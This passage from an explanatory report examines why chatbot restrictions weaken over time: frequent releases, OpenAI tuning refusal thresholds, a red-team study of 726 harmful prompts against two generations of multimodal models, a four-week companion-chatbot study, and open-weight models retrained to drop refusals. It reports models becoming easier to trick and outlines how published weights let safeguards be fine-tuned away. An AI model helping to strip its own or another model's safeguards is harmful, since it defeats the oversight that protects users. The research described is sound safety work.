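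Competition affects whether restrictions last by increasing the number of releases. OpenAI released new or updated models at least eight times between May and November 2026. If each release had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of seriously weakening some restriction, the chance of this happening at least once in eight releases would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. For a company that released two models in the same period, it would be 19%. Competing to release models more often can therefore weaken restrictions even if every manager wants to keep them. But frequent releases also let a company restore a weakened restriction sooner, as long as it notices the problem and treats the repair as urgent.

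OpenAI can now correct some problems more quickly. It trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November OpenAI adjusted the point at which both GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests, after finding that the models had become easier to trick. He thought this only partly solved the problem. The same kind of control could make a model more permissive, and outsiders would have trouble detecting either change because the model's name would stay the same.

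### Eight multimodal models, tested twice

OpenAI's scores are hard to compare over time because the tests keep changing. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) avoided this by giving the same 726 harmful prompts to two generations of models that accept both text and images. Twenty-six professional testers wrote the prompts. The researchers first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, then their successors, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. People gave the replies more than 82,000 harm ratings.

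The prompts succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models than against the older ones, and somewhat less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. The ranking of the model families changed less than their scores. Claude models still seemed the safest, largely because they refused often, and Pixtral models remained the most vulnerable. A buyer could therefore have used the old results to predict which family would be safest, but not whether that family's next model would be safer than its last.

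The results for GPT and Claude don't necessarily mean that their companies cared less about safety. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from flat refusals towards answering whatever part of a request it considered safe. Such answers are more useful to people with innocent questions, but they give a rater more text in which to find something harmful. Customers also dislike refusals, so a company would have reason to make this change whether it wanted to make money or to be more helpful. The study measured only replies, and two generations per family are too few to establish a trend. The prompts were meant to elicit harmful content in general, so the results are weak evidence about romance.

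### The same model over four weeks

A restriction may weaken even if the model doesn't change. As a conversation grows, the company's instructions make up a smaller share of the text the model responds to, and a memory feature may bring back affectionate exchanges from earlier weeks. OpenAI's simulated conversations partly test this, because they are long and the simulated user reacts to what the model says, but they don't reproduce a relationship that lasts a month.

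One study of companion conversations followed 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 over four weeks. The model asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions, but it also set more boundaries in some of the states the researchers distinguished. It is unclear whether this made the companion safer, because boundaries can protect someone from becoming dependent, but a question such as "are you safe right now?" can reveal an emergency. A test that counted only one of these behaviours would have recorded an improvement if it counted boundaries and a decline if it counted questions.

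The researchers inferred these patterns from the conversations, not from OpenAI's instructions or training records, so they could describe what the model did but not why. Participants also change what they talk about over a four-week study. Someone who has already explained a bad week at work gives the model less to ask about the next time, even if the model hasn't changed.

The findings don't show a commercial cause, and they don't fit one well. A company that wanted longer conversations would want its chatbot to ask more questions and set fewer boundaries, the opposite of what happened here. But the findings don't rule out such motives in companion apps, because the participants used a model that OpenAI had trained as a general assistant. An app that rewards its model for keeping users talking might show a different pattern after four weeks. To test for a commercial cause, researchers would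 have to randomly assign people to versions that differ only in that reward and follow them for at least as long.

### When other people can change the model

Restrictions are weakest once a company has published a model's weights. Anyone with the files and some computing power can train the model further on examples of the replies it used to refuse, and fairly few examples are often enough. The filters, system prompt and age prediction described earlier run on the company's servers, so they don't come with the files. The company's licence still applies, but the company can't see the conversations and will seldom learn of a breach. It also can't recall downloaded copies. The developer of a companion app that uses such a model no longer risks a supplier tightening its rules and upsetting paying users, and no longer pays a supplier for every message. The remaining limits are mostly those the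 developer chooses to keep, or that a regulator or app store can impose on the finished product.
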